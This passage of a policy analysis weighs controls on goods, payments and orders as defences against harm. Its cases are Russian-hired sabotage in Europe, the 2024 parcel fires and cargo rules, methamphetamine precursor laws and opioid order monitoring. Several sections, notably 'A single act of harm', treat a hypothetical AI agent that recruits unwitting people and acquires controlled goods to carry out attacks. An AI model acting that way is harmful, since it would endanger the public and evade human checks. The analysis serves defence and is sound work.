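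The size of the limit depends on how much of the harm needs controlled goods. Let s be the share of incidents that need them, e the share of those that the control stops, and d the share of the stopped incidents that go ahead by other means. The control then prevents a share

$$s \times e \times (1 - d)$$

of all incidents. In the IISS figures, explosives featured in 12 per cent of recorded incidents. Suppose that every one of these needed controlled goods, that controls stopped half of them, and that half of the frustrated attackers turned to arson. The controls would then prevent 3 per cent of all incidents.

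However, a count of incidents gives an explosion and a defaced wall the same weight. Explosives can kill many people at once, and their share of incidents has tripled in a year. The IISS also reports that a growing number of semi-skilled recruits use improvised devices. Controls that stopped a few of the worst attacks could be worth having even if they left the total almost unchanged. Likewise, controls on goods do little against AI agents trying to cause disruption, but may matter a great deal against the much smaller number of plans that depend on a scarce and dangerous product.

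Defenders need other measures against attacks that use ordinary goods. One is to protect the likely targets. In November 2026 Britain's defence ministry and its domestic security service, MI5, warned companies that support Ukraine's military about sabotage by hired proxies. Another is to disrupt the payments. *How money drives Russia’s sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that Europe's response should reflect that these people are recruited with money, not ideology. Payments may be a better point to intervene than the goods, but RUSI's Kinga Redlowska warns in *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that cryptocurrency and informal cash services move faster than legal cooperation between countries.

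### How dependable the recruits were

Organisers who hire strangers also have to deal with their faults. Wagner's contacts complained that the Leyton group had done the job clumsily and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Earl said he had received €5,000 in cryptocurrency. Reeves expected £8,000 and Mensah £20,000, and there is no evidence that Mensah got the money. Reeves may have discussed the later attacks mainly to trick Earl into paying him what he felt he was owed. Evans told police that he had been misleading Earl to get a refund on bad drugs. The record also shows that Evans asked whether the job could be done without hurting anyone.

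Other operations failed too. In September 2024 two pairs of recruits tried to burn equipment at a Lithuanian military supplier, and the second pair could not get it to catch fire. Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* reports that European security services say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded. Outsiders cannot easily check that claim, because the services choose which foiled plots to publicise and may count plots that would have failed anyway.

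Redlowska points out that even a failed attack can serve Russia by spreading fear and using up police time, but an AI agent pursuing a specific result would gain nothing from a botched job. If a plan needs five people to succeed in turn, and each succeeds seven times in ten, the whole plan works about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The unreliability of recruits therefore protects better against plans with many exact steps than against a single fire. An agent could try again with somebody else, but each new person it approaches might go to the police.

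Recruits also leave evidence. At Leyton, security cameras recorded two of the men, Mensah filmed the fire for Earl, and Reeves boasted to a friend about working for Wagner. Earl and others had deleted many messages, but police recovered enough to reconstruct the chain of command. After a failed attack on a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig airport in August 2026, DNA led investigators, through police databases in Lithuania and Finland, to a Belarusian suspect, as Federalna's *Njemačka identifikovala dvojicu osumnjičenih povezanih s Rusijom u slučaju napada dronovima* (2026) reports. A second suspect had flown out of Germany two days before the attack.

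These are solved cases, and careless people are easier to catch. Few of the 320 suspected attempts in Germany led to a named perpetrator, which suggests that many recruits leave too little evidence or that police cannot follow it up. When the evidence does identify someone, it is usually the recruit. Arresting recruits can still prevent the next attack, as the arrests of Earl and Reeves did.

The evidence on deterrence is weaker. People who act for money should be easier to put off than committed believers, especially if they hear that Mensah got ten years and probably no pay. The judge said the sentences for Earl, Reeves and Evans had to send a signal to other potential recruits, but nobody has measured how many people refused an offer because of such sentences. According to Small Wars Journal, European countermeasures probably explain part of the fall in sabotage in early 2025, though this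 is difficult to prove. Sabotage has since risen again. Burchell (2026), in *The Danger of Standing Still*, argues that Europe still has to restore deterrence, but he means deterring the Russian state. A government that feels safe can keep making offers even if most people turn them down.

Poland's internal security service reported in May 2026 that Russia was moving from individual recruits to "professional" networks. According to The Insider, Turkey detained 85 gang members in October in connection with an arson attack on a satellite ground station in Poland. If arrests and incompetence have made amateurs less useful, this shift is a partial success, but it also leaves the police facing more capable opponents.

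### The parcel fires and the rules that followed

Authorities could also intervene while goods are in transit. According to Lithuania's State Security Department (VSD), a Lithuanian man and his accomplices used DHL and DPD to send four parcels containing incendiary devices from Vilnius on 19 July 2024. Two were bound for Britain by air and two for Poland by road. One caught fire at Leipzig airport the next morning, shortly before workers were due to load it onto a cargo plane. *JIT Points to Suspected Russian Intelligence Role in Parcel Fires* (Riehle, 2026) adds that another ignited in a British warehouse and a third in a truck in Poland.

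Investigators from Germany, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland and Britain formed a joint team, coordinated by the EU agency Eurojust. Eurojust's *Joint investigation team disrupts group using self-igniting parcels for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the team identified 22 people suspected of working for Russian military intelligence. According to Polskie Radio, the organisers recruited participants through Telegram and personal contacts and paid them in cryptocurrency.

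Regulators outside Europe reacted within weeks. The US Transportation Security Administration issued two emergency directives, which it describes in *The Transportation Security Administration's Response to the Cargo and Mail Security Threat*. The first concerned the data that carriers submit before loading, so that officials could identify high-risk cargo. The second imposed extra security measures on certain shipments from people without an "established business relationship" with the carrier or a regulated freight agent. This second directive was meant to give immediate protection while officials worked out the technical details of the first. Canada followed with its own rule in September. FIDI Focus' *Tighter rules on air freight shipments after fires* (2024), from the international removals trade, reports that restrictions also applied to cargo for Australia, and that shippers had to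 verify their identity and describe their goods precisely. US customs began rejecting vague descriptions.

Testing whether a sender has a business relationship with the carrier is well suited to unwitting intermediaries because the result does not depend on what the sender knows. A parcel from a courier who believes it contains gifts gets the same additional checks as one from a courier who knows what is in it, because both couriers are strangers to the carrier. Air cargo is also a chokepoint because the number of carriers is limited and a regulator can reach them with one order.

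Introducing the rules this quickly caused problems for lawful shippers. FIATA, the international federation of freight forwarders, reported difficulties with the sudden requirements, and Lewis (2024) writes in *US and Canada impose swingeing security rules on airfreight from Europe* that some carriers responded by refusing all cargo from the region. The industry also complained that carriers applied the rules unevenly. A test based on existing relationships is likely to burden private senders and new businesses most, and almost all of them are harmless.

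The TSA concluded that its measures "proved an effective means to mitigate the inbound cargo threat". The agency was judging its own policy, and its conclusion is hard to test. The fires happened in Europe, on shipments bound for Britain and Poland, while the American rules covered cargo entering the United States. A lack of fires on American routes afterwards could mean that the rules worked, that the arrests broke up the group, or that nobody had been about to attack those routes. There is some evidence that the attackers were planning further operations. In August 2026 a German court convicted a Ukrainian man over a Russian parcel plot. The Jerusalem Post's *German court convicts Ukrainian man over Russian parcel bomb plot* reports the court's finding that the organisers had used shipments to look for opportunities for later sabotage. The TSA has since adjusted its emergency requirements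 after reviewing the threat.

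## Cold-medicine and precursor rules against methamphetamine

Controls on the ingredients of methamphetamine, an illegal stimulant, have a much longer record than the emergency rules on air cargo, which date only from 2024. The United States has tightened its methamphetamine controls repeatedly since 1989. Parcel fires are too rare for anyone to measure whether cargo rules prevent them, but methamphetamine does enough damage every month for researchers to see whether a new rule changed anything. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) reports that more than 169,000 Americans sought treatment for addiction to methamphetamine or amphetamine in 2005.

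### From wholesale records to the pharmacy counter

Methamphetamine's main precursors are also ingredients of common cold medicines. They require a complex industrial process to make, so a small number of manufacturers supply the world. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which summarises an investigation by a Portland newspaper, puts the number of factories at nine. Illegal producers therefore depended on diverting lawful supplies, which regulators could limit by controlling the wholesale trade.

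The first federal law took effect in November 1989. It required manufacturers, importers, exporters and distributors to keep records of their transactions, report losses and questionable deals, and give advance notice of large international shipments (Giommoni, 2024, *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*). Officials could inspect the records, suspend shipments and disqualify customers. Further rules took effect in August 1995, October 1996 and October 1997. According to Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, producers switched each time to products the latest law did not cover, and legislators then extended the controls to those products.

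Retail sales became the main target after 2000, when many small laboratories relied on medicines from ordinary shops. The federal drug agency recorded almost 24,000 domestic methamphetamine incidents in 2004. According to Mexico News Daily's *Methamphetamine is new drug of choice in Mexico’s domestic market*, that figure includes dump sites and seized equipment as well as laboratories. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states passed laws on these medicines. All 35 limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the products out of customers' reach. Most also required identification, and 24 required a logbook of buyers. In 2006, a federal law extended similar rules to the whole country.

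These retail rules apply whatever the buyer says the medicine is for. Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 went further and required a prescription, so a doctor judges whether the patient needs the product.

### The interruption of 1995

In mid-1995, federal action against precursor suppliers disrupted the methamphetamine market more abruptly than any later rule did. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what happened to the drug and its users, mainly in California.

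| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell by 35% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony arrests for the drug | Fell by 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |

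Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55 per cent, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The price recovered within four months, long before hospital admissions did. One likely reason is that buyers paying the old price were still getting a much weaker drug. Price alone therefore understates how long the intervention's effects lasted.

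Other data support a large effect in 1995, though not on every measure. Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, compared several national and local indicators. Emergency-department visits involving methamphetamine fell by 31 per cent nationally in the following year, while visits involving other drugs rose by 6 per cent. Among men arrested in San Diego, the share who tested positive fell from 41 per cent in 1994 to 29 per cent in 1996. However, the official price series showed no rise in 1995. A national series can easily miss a regional spike that lasted less than four months, but the tripled price is still the least certain of these results.

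The cause of the interruption is harder to establish than its size. A new federal law took effect in August 1995, and in the same year the authorities shut down a company that was diverting precursors. Dobkin and Nicosia studied the interruption and found that California's hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent. James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu studied the law and found a fall of 48 per cent. If these had been two separate effects, admissions would have fallen by about 74 per cent (1 − 0.50 × 0.52). Both teams almost certainly measured the same fall and attributed it to different causes.

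This matters to anyone who wants to repeat the success, because a law binds every seller while a closure removes one unusually important supplier. A law may also lead to closures, since inspectors who can read wholesale records are more likely to find such a supplier. Dobkin and Nicosia called the success "the result of a highly concentrated input supply market", in a passage quoted by the blog post *It’s hard to change a market*, and doubted that the same approach would work as well for drugs with more scattered sources.

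### What the systematic reviews found

*A systematic review of methamphetamine precursor regulations* (McKetin, Sutherland and colleagues, 2011) found ten studies that met its design standards. They covered 13 regulations and two company closures, all in North America. Seven of these 15 interventions reduced the supply or use of methamphetamine, by between 12 and 77 per cent depending on the measure, and the two closures had some of the largest effects. The review found no sign that users had switched to other types of drug, but it could not examine the rest of the synthetic drug market. Interventions usually failed because producers had another source of precursors or users could get imported methamphetamine.

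In 2025, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray updated this work in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* and extended it to heroin, cocaine and countries outside North America. They searched 13 databases for quantitative studies of drug supply, use or harm. A study qualified only if it was a controlled trial, compared places with and without the rule before and after its introduction, or followed an outcome over time with at least three measurements on each side of the change. Of more than 11,000 search results, 26 studies qualified. None was a randomised trial, and 20 came from the United States.

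These studies evaluated 37 interventions and found 14 effective: five of ten wholesale rules, seven of 25 retail rules, and both closures of companies. This comparison overstates the success of the retail rules, because several of their seven successes were falls in the number of laboratories that police found, which does not show that anyone used less of the drug.

The results of some of the most effective interventions differ by drug:

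| Drug | Intervention | Main changes | How long they lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin | US wholesale law, 1989 | Price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2 to 5 years |
| Cocaine | US wholesale law, 1989 | Price up 36%, seizures down 28% | 1 to 2 years |
| Cocaine | US rule on one chemical, 2006 | Price doubled, past-year use down 32% | At least 7 years |
| Methamphetamine | US wholesale law, 1989 | Hospital admissions in California down 35% | Up to 3 years |
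| Methamphetamine | US law, second phase, 1997 | Hospital admissions in three western states down 25% to 77% | Partial rebound after 1 year, still lower after 8 |
| Methamphetamine | Closure of a Mexican company, 2007 | Treatment admissions in Mexico down 56%, past-month use in the US down 45% | About 1 year for treatment, at least 7 for use |

Giommoni and colleagues conclude that effects on methamphetamine typically last from four months to two years, although some they list lasted considerably longer. They think the methamphetamine market recovers faster than the heroin and cocaine markets because its producers can change methods and move operations more easily.

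The 23 ineffective interventions failed for three reasons. Some applied to chemicals that illegal producers were not using. Others targeted small producers, while large ones supplied most of the drug from elsewhere. The rest disrupted supply only until traffickers found new sources or routes. Controlling a chemical that producers do not yet use may sometimes be worthwhile, because it can deprive them of a fallback. A before-and-after study would count such a rule as a failure even if it worked, because nothing would change when it took effect.

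### How far to trust the large effects

Twenty-four of the 26 studies are interrupted time series. In the simplest version of this method, the researcher fits a line to monthly data and asks whether it jumps when the rule takes effect:

$$Y_t = a + bt + cD_t + e_t.$$

Here $Y_t$ is the outcome in month $t$, such as hospital admissions, $b$ is the existing trend and $e_t$ is random variation. $D_t$ is 0 before the rule and 1 afterwards, so $c$ measures the jump. But $c$ also includes the effect of anything else that changed at the same time. Giommoni and colleagues judged seven of the 26 studies to be at high risk of this error. Better studies add a comparison, for example with drugs that the rule should not affect.

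Some or even most of the apparent benefit of the 1989 precursor law may have come from something else. Reuter and Caulkins point out that in August of that year a drug syndicate murdered the leading candidate for the Colombian presidency, and the Colombian and American governments responded with a crackdown that sent cocaine prices up sharply. Emergency visits involving cocaine, heroin and marijuana then fell by about as much as visits involving methamphetamine, whose decline Cunningham and Liu attributed to the precursor law. The same doubt applies to the rise in cocaine prices after 1989, because the crackdown was aimed at cocaine.

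The evidence also depends heavily on Cunningham's team, which produced 12 of the 26 studies, including the only one on heroin. Giommoni (2024) examined all twelve and raised several objections. Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from the coca field to an American street, yet the studies found that prices and purity changed as soon as a chemical rule took effect. Colombia changed its strategy in 2006, shortly before the most successful cocaine rule, and its cocaine seizures rose by 60 per cent over the next three years. Three Canadian rules introduced within about a year of each other seemed to have opposite effects on the purity of methamphetamine in the United States. Giommoni doesn't conclude that the research is wrong, and he finds the results for American methamphetamine in the 1990s convincing because Dobkin and Nicosia confirmed them independently.

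The 1995 interruption is therefore the best evidence that controls on precursors can sharply reduce harm. The longest-lasting effects were on cocaine, but they need confirmation. Giommoni and colleagues suggest a way to test them. Every country that uses cocaine imports it from South America, so if an American rule on a chemical disrupted production there, other countries should have had shortages too.

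### Fewer laboratories, the same amount of drugs

States introduced their 2004 to 2006 laws at different times, which allows a stronger study design. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg compared the change in states that had just adopted a law with the change over the same months in states that had not. A national event such as a police campaign would affect both groups, so its effect would cancel out. They also adjusted for differences between states and for each state's own trend.

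The laws reduced the number of laboratories by 36 per cent. Small laboratories declined most, so the researchers estimate that domestic production fell by less, about 25 per cent. But they found no evidence that the drug's quality-adjusted price rose. They also found no significant change in drug arrests or in positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients. People in these states seem to have kept using methamphetamine, with supplies from elsewhere replacing the lost production.

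Freylejer and Orr (2023), in *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets*, estimated the effect of the controls with an economic model of US production and imports from Mexico. The controls raised domestic producers' costs by 114 to 190 per cent, but imports prevented 62 to 83 per cent of the price increase that would otherwise have followed. In areas near the border, the share of methamphetamine that was imported rose from about 60 per cent to between 75 and 85 per cent.

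The laws did some good despite displacement. Making methamphetamine is hazardous and leaves toxic waste, and Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg count the decline in laboratories as a success in itself. Similarly, police found 50 to 77 per cent fewer laboratories, depending on the study, after Mississippi introduced its prescription rule, but the price of the drug did not change. Oregon's prescription rule had no measurable effect, probably because earlier rules had already left the state with few laboratories.

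Elsewhere, displacement sometimes made the problem worse. After Canada tightened its rules in 2003 and 2004, hospital admissions related to methamphetamine rose twice, by about 20 per cent each time. One explanation is that larger and more skilled groups replaced small producers, although Giommoni (2024) notes that other research found a growing number of sellers in Canada then. In the Czech Republic, new retail rules changed neither arrests nor hospital admissions for poisoning. The researchers blamed organised groups that bought precursors in neighbouring countries with looser rules.

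Queensland in Australia introduced an electronic system for recording pharmacy sales, and police began to find more laboratories once 90 per cent of pharmacies had joined. The increase may mean that the system failed to discourage production, or that it succeeded in leading police to laboratories they would otherwise have missed. Laboratory counts alone cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, and researchers also saw changes in police practice and rising imports at the time.

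When production moves to another country, controls there can still work. By 2007 much of the American supply came from Mexico, and the closure of a Mexican company accused of illegally importing precursors reduced treatment admissions by 56 per cent in Mexico and 48 per cent in Texas. After Mexico banned the main precursors outright a year later, admissions fell by only 15 per cent there and did not detectably change in the United States, perhaps because the closure had already removed the most important supply. As in 1995, targeting the right supplier helped more than passing the strictest rule.

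### The market in 2026

Thirty-seven years after the first American law, the world market for methamphetamine is larger than ever. *Methamphetamine*, part of the 2026 World Drug Report from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), reports the highest seizures yet in 2024 and long-term growth of about 13 per cent a year. Seizures fell in North America that year but grew fastest in newer markets, especially in Europe. UN News (2026) adds that supply now comes from North America, West and Southern Africa and Southwest Asia as well as Myanmar.

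UNODC's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories* reports that seizures of the drug roughly tripled between 2014 and 2024, but the amount of precursors that authorities intercepted fell by 85 per cent and the number of laboratories they dismantled fell by 94 per cent. UNODC attributes the difference to production moving to larger sites and to countries with weaker controls. Part of the fall in laboratories comes from countries narrowing their definition of a laboratory to leave out places used for storage, packaging and dumping.

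Producers have also kept changing their ingredients. Between 2014 and 2021 they relied increasingly on one group of precursors, and when some of these came under international control, producers in some countries seem to have gone back to an older group. Giommoni and colleagues recommend that neighbouring countries coordinate their rules and that regulators consider likely alternatives before they restrict a chemical. Better monitoring could also help. NSDPI's *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026), which began from the trade in fentanyl precursors, found that the total volume of shipments had barely changed since 2020, but the routes, companies and types of chemical had changed greatly. It argues that analysts who watch only the total will miss these changes.

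Large foreign producers can now undercut other producers in distant markets. The Spinoff's *The price of meth has been plunging in NZ* reports that, according to Australian authorities, Mexican cartels can supply methamphetamine for less than a third of the price Asian producers charge.

This growth shows that precursor controls have not kept methamphetamine scarce over the long term. The controls cannot be blamed for all of it, because demand, smuggling and the cost of production have also changed since 1989, and nobody knows how large the market would be without the controls.

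### Were the rules worth their cost?

In *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, Benjamin Blemings and Scott Cunningham (2024) review the work of James Cunningham's team and later studies. They judge that the controls were likely cost-effective at first. Producers then adjusted and the benefits shrank, but the restrictions stayed in place and people with colds could not avoid them. Over time, these burdens may have offset much of what society had gained.

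Reuter and Caulkins had warned of this in 2003. They argued that researchers were measuring the height of the initial effect when they should have been measuring the total over time, and that the costs to lawful users belonged in the same calculation. Suppose that a rule's yearly benefit starts at $b$ and halves every $h$ years, while its yearly cost stays at $c$. After $T$ years the net benefit is

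$$N(T) = \int_0^T \left(b\,2^{-t/h} - c\right)dt.$$

If the benefit starts at ten times the cost and halves every year, it falls below the cost after about 3.3 years, but the accumulated surplus doesn't run out until about year 14. After a decade, a historian could therefore call the rule a success, even though lawmakers would have done better to repeal it years earlier.

These numbers are invented, and the real ones are largely missing. Giommoni (2024) points out that no one has explored the side effects on lawful industries and the wider public, even though many of the controlled chemicals have ordinary industrial uses. Repeal could also lead producers back to the original source. If they moved to other sources because a control blocks the original one, the control will seem to have no effect in the data even though it is still blocking that source. The recent return to older precursors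 in some countries is a reason for caution about repeal.

The balance of benefits and burdens also seems to differ between rules. Most of the large early gains followed wholesale controls and the closure of companies, which ordinary patients hardly notice. The burden on people with colds comes mainly from the retail laws, whose clearest benefit was fewer laboratories. Weighing the gains of the 1990s against the inconvenience at today's pharmacy counter credits the retail laws with the success of other measures. When the rules are judged separately, wholesale controls have the stronger case, and the case for the retail laws depends on how much one values protecting neighbours, children and police officers from the dangers of home laboratories.

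### A single act of harm

Most of these studies examine what happened to a market with constant demand. Thousands of users want methamphetamine every week, so someone will earn money by finding a new source, and others can copy the solution. A person or an AI agent planning one attack has no such market to supply it. But it needs to succeed just once, so a control that only reduces the average amount available may not be enough.

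This changes the value of delay. When a drug becomes scarce for eighteen months, the benefit is the harm avoided during those months. When a single attack is delayed, the harm may still happen in full, or the delay may prevent it altogether, because the police discover the plan, an accomplice backs out or the opportunity passes. If the chance of one of these events is $q$ in each month, and the months are independent, the chance that the plan fails during a delay of $m$ months is

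$$1-(1-q)^m.$$

With $q$ at 5 per cent, a four-month delay stops the plan about 19 per cent of the time, and an eighteen-month delay about 60 per cent. So an interruption that drug researchers would rightly call temporary could prevent most attacks of this kind. But if nobody is looking for the planner and the planner can wait, $q$ is close to zero and the delay achieves very little. An AI agent does not get bored or frightened, so stopping the plan would depend more on others discovering it, though the agent's human intermediaries can still lose patience or talk.

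We cannot use the methamphetamine record to estimate how long such a delay would be. Recovery took months partly because producers had to learn about the shortage and find new suppliers, and partly because they had to move goods or rebuild production. A capable AI agent might shorten the search considerably but could do much less about the physical work. According to Giommoni and colleagues, research has yet to establish how criminal groups learn of shortages and find alternatives, so nobody can say which part of the delay was longer.

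The retail laws may be more relevant to preventing a single attack than their poor reputation suggests. They failed to reduce drug use mainly because large producers did not depend on shops and could supply the small laboratories' former customers. But the laws did put many small producers out of business, and a planner who sends an intermediary to a local shop for one purchase has more in common with them than with the large producers. Whether a similar rule would stop an attack depends largely on whether the planner can buy the finished product elsewhere, as methamphetamine users could.

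These studies provide less evidence about identity checks and sales records in particular. States usually introduced these measures together with purchase limits and storage rules, and most of the studies evaluate each law as a whole. Giommoni and colleagues therefore cannot say which component reduced supply, or how much depended on enforcement. The studies also do not measure how well the checks work when the customer is an unwitting intermediary.

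## Prescription opioids and the monitoring of suspicious orders

People can misuse opioid painkillers such as oxycodone as sold, whereas cold medicine has to be turned into methamphetamine in a laboratory. Regulators cannot take opioids off the market, because patients in severe pain need them. American law therefore requires a licensed person or company at every step between the factory and the patient, and each is expected to refuse a transaction that looks suspicious.

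More than a million Americans have died of overdoses involving opioids since 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Opioid Litigation* (2025). The deaths came in three waves, the first from misused and diverted prescription opioids, the second from heroin, and the third from fentanyl, a much stronger opioid that now comes largely from illegal producers. Controls on medicines can act directly only on the first wave, but they may have contributed to the second if people turned to heroin when tablets became harder to get or misuse.

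### The closed system

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 requires everyone who makes, imports, distributes, prescribes or dispenses controlled medicines to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), unless the law exempts them. These medicines are supposed to pass only between registrants until they reach a patient with a prescription. Lawyers call this a closed system of distribution, and any transaction outside it counts as diversion.

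| Who | What they can check | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriber | The patient's condition and past prescriptions | Decline to prescribe |
| Pharmacist | The prescription and the person presenting it | Decline to dispense |
| Distributor | A pharmacy's orders over time | Block an order and report it |
| DEA | Shipments and reports from the whole country | Limit production, suspend or revoke a registration |

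DEA also limits how much of each of the most strictly controlled drugs manufacturers may produce each year. Distributors must send the agency records of their shipments and report suspicious orders, which include orders of unusual size or frequency and orders that differ substantially from a pharmacy's normal pattern.

In principle, prescription opioids are controlled much more tightly than cold medicines. A diverted tablet has usually passed several professionals who could have stopped it, and most of them left a record.

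### Reports that nobody could find

The Justice Department, which oversees DEA, examined how the system had worked between 2010 and 2017. Its Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) concluded that DEA had responded slowly to the epidemic and made poor use of its data and powers.

Its most striking finding was that the national database DEA created in 2008 for suspicious-order reports held reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. The other firms had not necessarily broken the law, because the regulations required them to notify their local DEA office, and most reports went there. Local staff never uploaded these reports, and DEA could not find them when the inspectors asked for them. As a result, nobody could compare reports from different firms.

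DEA's main record of shipments was more complete but slow. Some companies reported monthly and others quarterly, so analysts waited for a full year of data before they looked for patterns. They might not see a 2018 problem until 2019. The database also left out some controlled medicines, and the inspector general wanted it to cover them all.

Vetting was also weak, especially when people who had lost a registration applied again. The inspector general proposed giving staff a national record of past revocations and making them explain in writing why they had registered any of these people again.

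Meanwhile, DEA allowed production to grow. The oxycodone quota was almost four and a half times as large in 2013 as in 2002, and DEA made its first large cut, of about a quarter, in 2017. Setting a quota is hard, as DEA told congressional auditors in 2003, because it has to cover every legitimate patient without supplying the illegal market. But DEA did not depend on anyone's report here, as it did in other parts of the system, because it had approved the increase itself.

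The review also gives a wrong growth rate for opioid overdose deaths, which matters for judging DEA. It states that the death rate grew by 71 per cent a year from 2013 to 2017. The rate was 15 per 100,000 people in 2017, so growth that fast would put it below 2 in 2013, but it was already nearly 3 in 2000. The 71 per cent matches the official figure for synthetic opioids such as fentanyl. Deaths from all opioids grew much more slowly, and much of the increase after 2013 came from illegal drugs that pharmacies had not ordered.

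### The power that DEA stopped using

DEA's strongest tool is the immediate suspension order, which at once bars a registrant from handling controlled medicines. The agency issued 59 of these orders in fiscal year 2011, 45 in 2012, 14 in 2013, and no more than ten in any of the next four years.

A former DEA official told the inspectors that two large operations against clinics in Florida had inflated the earlier numbers. The review's figures show that these operations explain only part of the decline. Of the 142 orders from 2010 to 2012, 65 were in Florida and 77 were elsewhere, or about 26 a year outside Florida. From 2013 to 2017 there were 42 orders outside Florida, or about eight a year, a fall of about two thirds.

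In 2012 a judge temporarily blocked DEA's suspension of a large distributor because the agency had not shown him enough evidence, and some staff said they became more cautious afterwards. Investigators and DEA lawyers were also working together so badly that a former acting head of the agency said the relationship had historically been "toxic". DEA itself pointed to falling prescriptions and to registrants who voluntarily gave up their registrations. The decline began years before 2016, when a law that critics often blame for it raised the standard of proof.

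The usual alternative to a suspension was an order to show cause, which lets a registrant keep trading until DEA reaches a final decision. From 2010 to 2017, the head of the agency took an average of ten months to decide after receiving the administrative judge's recommendation. The average fell to about three and a half months in 2017, although only four cases had been decided that year.

DEA headquarters also judged local offices by whether they completed a fixed list of inspections. One office ran its own operation against pharmacies dispensing large amounts of pills, and 134 registrants gave up their registrations. The manager said her superiors did not appreciate the operation, because it was not on the list. DEA loosened these requirements in 2018.

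### What the shipment records revealed

DEA had kept its shipment records largely confidential. In July 2019, after newspapers won access to part of them through the opioid litigation, The Washington Post published *76 billion opioid pills*, named for the number of oxycodone and hydrocodone tablets that companies shipped to pharmacies and other buyers across the country between 2006 and 2012. Annual shipments rose from 8.4 billion to 12.6 billion over that period.

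A large shipment does not prove diversion. Most of these tablets probably went to people with prescriptions, and a pharmacy beside a cancer hospital should order more than one in a small town. But the records let outsiders compare counties, pharmacies and distributors for the first time, and they show that the growth was visible in data the government already held.

According to the Press Herald, DEA did bring civil and administrative cases against more than a dozen distributors in the decade after 2006, and federal prosecutors filed the first criminal charges against such companies in 2019. By then, states and local governments had filed thousands of lawsuits against companies that made, promoted, shipped or dispensed opioids.

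### The distributors' settlement

Three distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), settled most of these claims in an agreement that took effect in April 2022. They agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years and, for ten years, to follow detailed rules for monitoring orders. An annex to the agreement, *Injunctive Relief* (2022), sets out the rules, many of which address ways that monitoring can fail.

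Each distributor sets a threshold for how much of a given medicine each pharmacy it supplies may buy in a period. It calculates the threshold with a statistical model that accounts for the pharmacy's size, its past orders and the orders of similar pharmacies nearby. If an order exceeds the threshold, the distributor must block it and report it to the states that want such reports. The report must give specific reasons, not just state that the order was unusually large.

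Reporting a suspicious order doesn't stop the medicine from reaching the pharmacy unless an official acts in time, which DEA often failed to do. Under the settlement, distributors must also block the order, so the medicine stays in the warehouse even if nobody reads the report.

The rules also bar sales staff from setting thresholds or supervising the people who do, and their commission may not depend on targets for controlled medicines. Nobody may warn a pharmacy that it is approaching its threshold or suggest that it ask for a higher one. If a pharmacy asks, compliance staff must examine its records before they agree. They also visit pharmacies, sometimes unannounced. Each distributor reviews 500 customers a year, half of them the largest buyers of the most commonly diverted medicines. An outside monitor audits how the companies set their thresholds.

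A distributor knows about its own sales but not its competitors', so the settlement also provides for a shared Clearinghouse. The National Opioid Settlement's *Clearinghouse RFP* (2022), which invited companies to build it, describes a system to collect and analyse sales and dispensing data across the industry. State officials could search the data, and a distributor would learn when another had cut off a pharmacy over suspected diversion.

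### Monitoring in 2026

These duties bind the three distributors until about April 2032. McKesson says it uses algorithms to look for suspicious orders and block shipments. Under separate settlements, large pharmacy chains must check prescriptions for warning signs and may not punish pharmacists for missing targets that depend on selling controlled medicines.

The agreement's timetable implied that the Clearinghouse would be collecting data by late 2023. In an optional later stage, due by about the end of 2025, it could take over setting thresholds and managing orders for distributors that wanted this. Neither the timetable nor the audits are evidence that the system reduces diversion, because the timetable shows only what the parties planned and the audits mainly test whether companies follow the procedure. To judge the procedure itself, researchers would need to know how many blocked orders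 really were diversion and how much diversion went undetected.

The thresholds also affect patients. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the thresholds have made some pharmacies hesitant to order and dispense buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid addiction. When diversion is rare, most flagged orders can be harmless even if the check is fairly accurate. A false alarm on a buprenorphine order may leave someone without the treatment that keeps them off illegal opioids.

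The federal rules have changed more slowly. Congress passed a law on suspicious orders in 2018, and in 2020 DEA proposed regulations to implement it. DEA's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions* describes a "two-option framework", under which a company that receives a questionable order could either refuse and report it at once, or investigate first and ship it only if the investigation removed every suspicion. Reports would go to one central database, which would correct the failure the inspectors found. DEA's list of notices (2026) includes a request for comments on suspicious orders in July, but no final rule on them between June and 2 December.

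The same list gives an idea of where DEA now directs its enforcement. It contains about 50 registration decisions from those six months, one of which DEA later withdrew. More than 40 concern individual doctors, dentists, nurses and other practitioners, and at least four concern pharmacies. None concerns the three big distributors, whose conduct the settlement now governs.

### Databases that prescribers must consult

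Distributors monitor pharmacies but do not know who the patients are. State prescription-monitoring databases record which controlled medicines each patient has received, who prescribed them and which pharmacy dispensed them. A doctor who checks the database can see whether a patient already has the same medicine from another prescriber.

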